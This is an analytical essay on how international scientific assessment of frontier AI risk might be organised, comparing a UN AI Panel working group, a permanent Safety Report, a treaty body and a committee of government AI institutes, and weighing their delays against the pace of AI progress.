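The paper warned that the commission might have to hold conferences and publish research agendas before it had much to assess, because scientists had published little on the risks of advanced AI. It also warned that a broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but bring in political interests, and that AI had no established discipline like climate science to resist them. The paper concluded that less formal panels might keep up better with the technology. Governments have since created something like both. The UN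 AI Panel has the commission's breadth, though governments are not members, and the Safety Report resembles the less formal panels.

Some technology executives and policy experts wanted a panel on safety alone. They published their plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), on 27 October, days before the Bletchley summit. The group included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had drawn the comparison with the climate panel eight days earlier in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023).

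At the summit, governments agreed to support the Safety Report, which covers much the same subject but has no standing panel behind it. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* attacked even this step. The paper, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, called the idea bad and the IPCC's own reports only "supposedly authoritative".

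The plan closest to the present arrangement came in 2024 from Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, who suggested two separate assessments. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a UN panel would cover benefits as well as risks and involve policymakers much as the IPCC does, while the Safety Report would continue with a focus on advanced AI. Both assessments now exist, but policymakers can do little more than comment on the UN panel's work, and the Safety Report has no long-term host.

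In 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argued that the Safety Report gathers evidence, but that no process brings AI researchers to agreement on what the evidence means. The paper proposed that NeurIPS, a conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, try a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views. It suggested starting with the questions of which model tests are trustworthy and where regulators should set thresholds.

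Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, but the paper answers this well by arguing that choosing reliable tests is a scientific question. It is less convincing on independence, because it concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money and assumes conflict-of-interest rules will deal with this. It is a position paper, so it did not commit anyone at NeurIPS to anything.

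Other researchers would attach the science to a treaty, though these treaties are only proposals. Most of the drafts reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Somebody would also have to lower the limit as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. One draft would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, while two other researchers want it revised as often as every couple of months.

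In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 world leaders, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and the call creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

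Such an institution would be much closer to the Governance Organization of 2023 than to the commission. It would still need scientific advice, because somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the leaders did not specify who.

### The Bridgetown call

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In his address Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But the call he announced at the close was only for governments to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX.

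The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. It would not be a treaty. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it should help each country build its own means of assessing and managing risk. Those means are unequal. Gill said high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six.

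The hosts' declaration contains no firm promises of money, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for his proposed fund to build countries' AI capacity, but the declaration lists no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

Press accounts of the summit mention no new scientific body for the framework. The UN AI Panel is the obvious candidate for that role. It held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), and it had just issued a brief on testing models in local languages. The panel could advise governments on which tests to adopt, but it could not provide the oversight, because that requires examining the models and the panel's mandate limits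 it to existing research.

### One question in four places

Suppose a company announces a new class of model that can run research projects for weeks without supervision, and governments ask a panel whether it raises the risk of loss of control.

A panel would have to give a reasoned judgement of frontier AI risk because it could not produce a dependable number. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant list the ways it can fail and estimate how likely each one is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this works badly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list all the failures in advance. Researchers have not agreed on a best method, and most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. The panel's placement would determine what evidence it could use and who would accept its judgement.

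| | UN AI Panel working group | Permanent Safety Report | Treaty body | Committee of government AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Exists; the panel can form the group itself | Exists, without a long-term host | Needs a new treaty | Each government instructs its own institute |
| Data access | Published material | Published material | Whatever the treaty makes companies disclose | Private test results, if companies agree |
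| Military uses | Excluded | Little published evidence | For the parties to negotiate | Cleared staff might see some evidence |
| Approval | The panel's members | The chair, after comments | Experts write, parties decide what to do | Each institute's government |
| Main overlap | Safety Report | UN AI Panel | Small, if the parties set the questions | Safety Report, if the institutes publish assessments |
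| Developing-country seats | Members from every region | Some of 29 countries, no quotas | For the parties to negotiate | Kenya alone among the network's founders |

A working group of the UN AI Panel could start within weeks, since the panel needs nobody's permission to form one or to write a brief. The group would have difficulty getting evidence, however. The panel could draw on outside investigations for its Hugging Face brief, but the developer's account of a new model may be the only one available. In September Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to join the panel's work, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. They could explain how companies run their tests, but the group could not cite much of what they know because it would be confidential.

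If a defence ministry were the model's first large customer, the limit to non-military uses would mean that the group could assess only the civilian version, leaving governments to guess how far its findings applied to the military one. The whole panel is balanced by region, but a small group of specialists on AI control might come mostly from countries with large laboratories unless the panel reserved places for people from other countries.

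Loss of control is a core subject of the Safety Report. Its writers already know the research and could publish a short update, as they did twice in 2025, but they would have the same shortage of evidence. Governments could fix this when they choose a permanent host for the report, by letting a few writers read test results in confidence and requiring the report to disclose how far each finding depended on those results. Companies would have to agree, and governments that granted such access might want more control over the text in return.

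A permanent report could add developing countries without much delay. Government nominees only comment on drafts, so 60 of them would not slow the work much more than 29 do. The added nominees would have little power for the same reason. A permanent host would change almost nothing about the report's coverage of military uses, because armed forces publish little about their own systems.

A treaty body would be best placed to inform the decision, much as the ozone panels are. The treaty's parties would ask whether the new models required a lower threshold or a new rule, and they could act on the answer. Of these arrangements, only a treaty could also oblige companies in every member state to hand over test results. But a threshold based on computing power might miss the new models altogether if the advance came from better training methods.

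Military systems would be the hardest part of the negotiation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* predicts that some states would stay out of a strict agreement for fear that others would cheat undetected or that inspectors would learn their secrets. If the parties exempted military work, a developer could move a restricted project into a defence programme. Negotiators might settle for a modest arrangement at first. The IAEA, for example, began under a statute approved in 1956 and took on a wider role under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

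A treaty body would give developing countries their best chance of guaranteed seats, like those they obtained in the ozone treaty's fund. But under one campaign group's draft, the United States and China would agree first and the European Union next, and countries that joined later would have to accept terms they had not negotiated. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, and that existing European law and laws against hacking could restrain them now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

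A committee of government AI institutes would probably have access to the most information. The British and American institutes have already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Some researchers would reserve the most sensitive tests for public bodies whose staff have security clearance, and such staff might also be able to consider military evidence. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to trust its results. For most frontier models outside China, the committee would depend on what the American institute was allowed to share.

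The committee could therefore reach the best-informed answer but be unable to publish its reasons. Each government would also control what its own institute released, and a government with a leading AI company in its country would have a motive to withhold a bad result. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have suggested that the institutes produce joint reports once or twice a year, which would compete directly with the Safety Report.

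Outsiders would have little reason to trust this group's conclusions. Ten countries, none of them developing countries, and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which began the institutes' cooperation. Kenya joined the group later that year. China has no single official institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The Oxford researchers also propose regional institutes, which would help countries that cannot afford their own but would still need a source of funding.

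### How long governments would wait

The delay before a panel's first assessment can be counted from the decision to create the panel or from its founding. Governments decided to create a chemicals panel in March 2022 and founded it in June 2025. Its first assessments could appear in 2030 at the earliest. They agreed to create the UN AI Panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and founded it through the resolution of August 2025. That panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

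METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, offers a way to compare these delays with the pace of AI. It estimates how long a task AI systems can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that this length was doubling every 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. Dividing each delay by 4.2 gives the number of doublings that would fit into it at that rate:

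| Panel and starting point | Months to first assessment | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, from the decision to have a panel | 94–106 | 22–25 |
| Chemicals, from the founding | 54–66 | 13–16 |
| UN AI Panel, from the Compact | 21 | 5 |
| UN AI Panel, from the resolution | 10 | 2.4 |

Even the shortest of these delays is long enough for the length of task AI models can complete to grow about fivefold. From the Compact to the report, it would have grown more than thirtyfold. Twenty-two doublings would multiply it by over four million, which suggests that nobody should project the trend that far. Even in the short run, the measure is limited because it covers mainly software work and does not directly track danger. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

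A panel is founded only once, so the gap between its reports may matter more than the time it takes to set up. At the same rate, the length of task would grow about sevenfold between annual reports. It would grow by only about half a doubling in the ten weeks that the UN AI Panel took to produce its Hugging Face brief. A panel has to be able to publish short updates to answer a question about a new class of model in time. A treaty body could do that too, but only after negotiators had finished the treaty. The climate convention's negotiators took 16 months from their first meeting to signature, which was quick for a treaty but would be long enough for nearly four doublings.

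### One broad panel or a separate narrow one

The argument for a single broad panel is that more governments would hear its findings on frontier AI risk. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, which summarises the UN AI Panel's preliminary report. Companies in those two countries develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. Other governments cannot control these companies alone, but they can make joint demands if they agree on the facts. Many of them will come to a panel that also studies jobs, languages and access to AI, where they will also hear its findings on loss of control.

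A single panel would also save experts from reviewing the same research twice. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* warns that parallel efforts can fragment agreement, even where they would be useful for gathering evidence. Many efforts already exist, and Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants to connect the Safety Report with the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and a forthcoming report on AI safety from the global South. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, would also link the government institutes to the UN AI Panel so they could jointly decide what to measure.

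The best reply is that broad agreement can hide the most serious risks. The NeurIPS paper repeats the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours outcomes scientists can estimate and plays down extreme ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. An economist and an expert on child safety might sincerely agree to a cautious sentence about loss of control because neither can judge a stronger one. The UN AI Panel did devote its first brief to the subject, but that brief followed a public attack, and a panel on frontier risk should ideally notice the danger before an attack happens.

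Supporters of a separate narrow panel can argue that its members would follow the same few risks continuously and could acknowledge disagreement without holding up chapters on schools or farming. If the General Assembly ended the UN AI Panel's mandate, which it may reconsider from September 2027, governments would still have an assessment of the gravest risks. Two panels could also catch each other's mistakes.

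A narrow panel, however, may mainly convince people who were already worried. Scientists who doubt that AI could escape human control have less reason to spend unpaid months on a panel about it, and governments with more immediate problems have less reason to send anyone. The panel's warnings could be correct and still have little influence on most governments. The two existing assessments also have too much in common, including Bengio's involvement, to be a good check on each other.

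Two panels seem better for now, mainly because frontier systems change too quickly for governments to rely on one body whose mandate is due for review. But the panels would have to be more separate than they are, and Bengio would need to give up one of his posts. On the loss-of-control question, the Safety Report's writers could produce the technical assessment, using test results from the government institutes. UN panel members who had no part in it could then check the reasoning and work out what it meant for countries that cannot test the model. If the Safety Report still has no permanent host when the Assembly reviews the UN panel, governments should consider moving the report's writers and its rules on outside review and recorded dissent into that panel.
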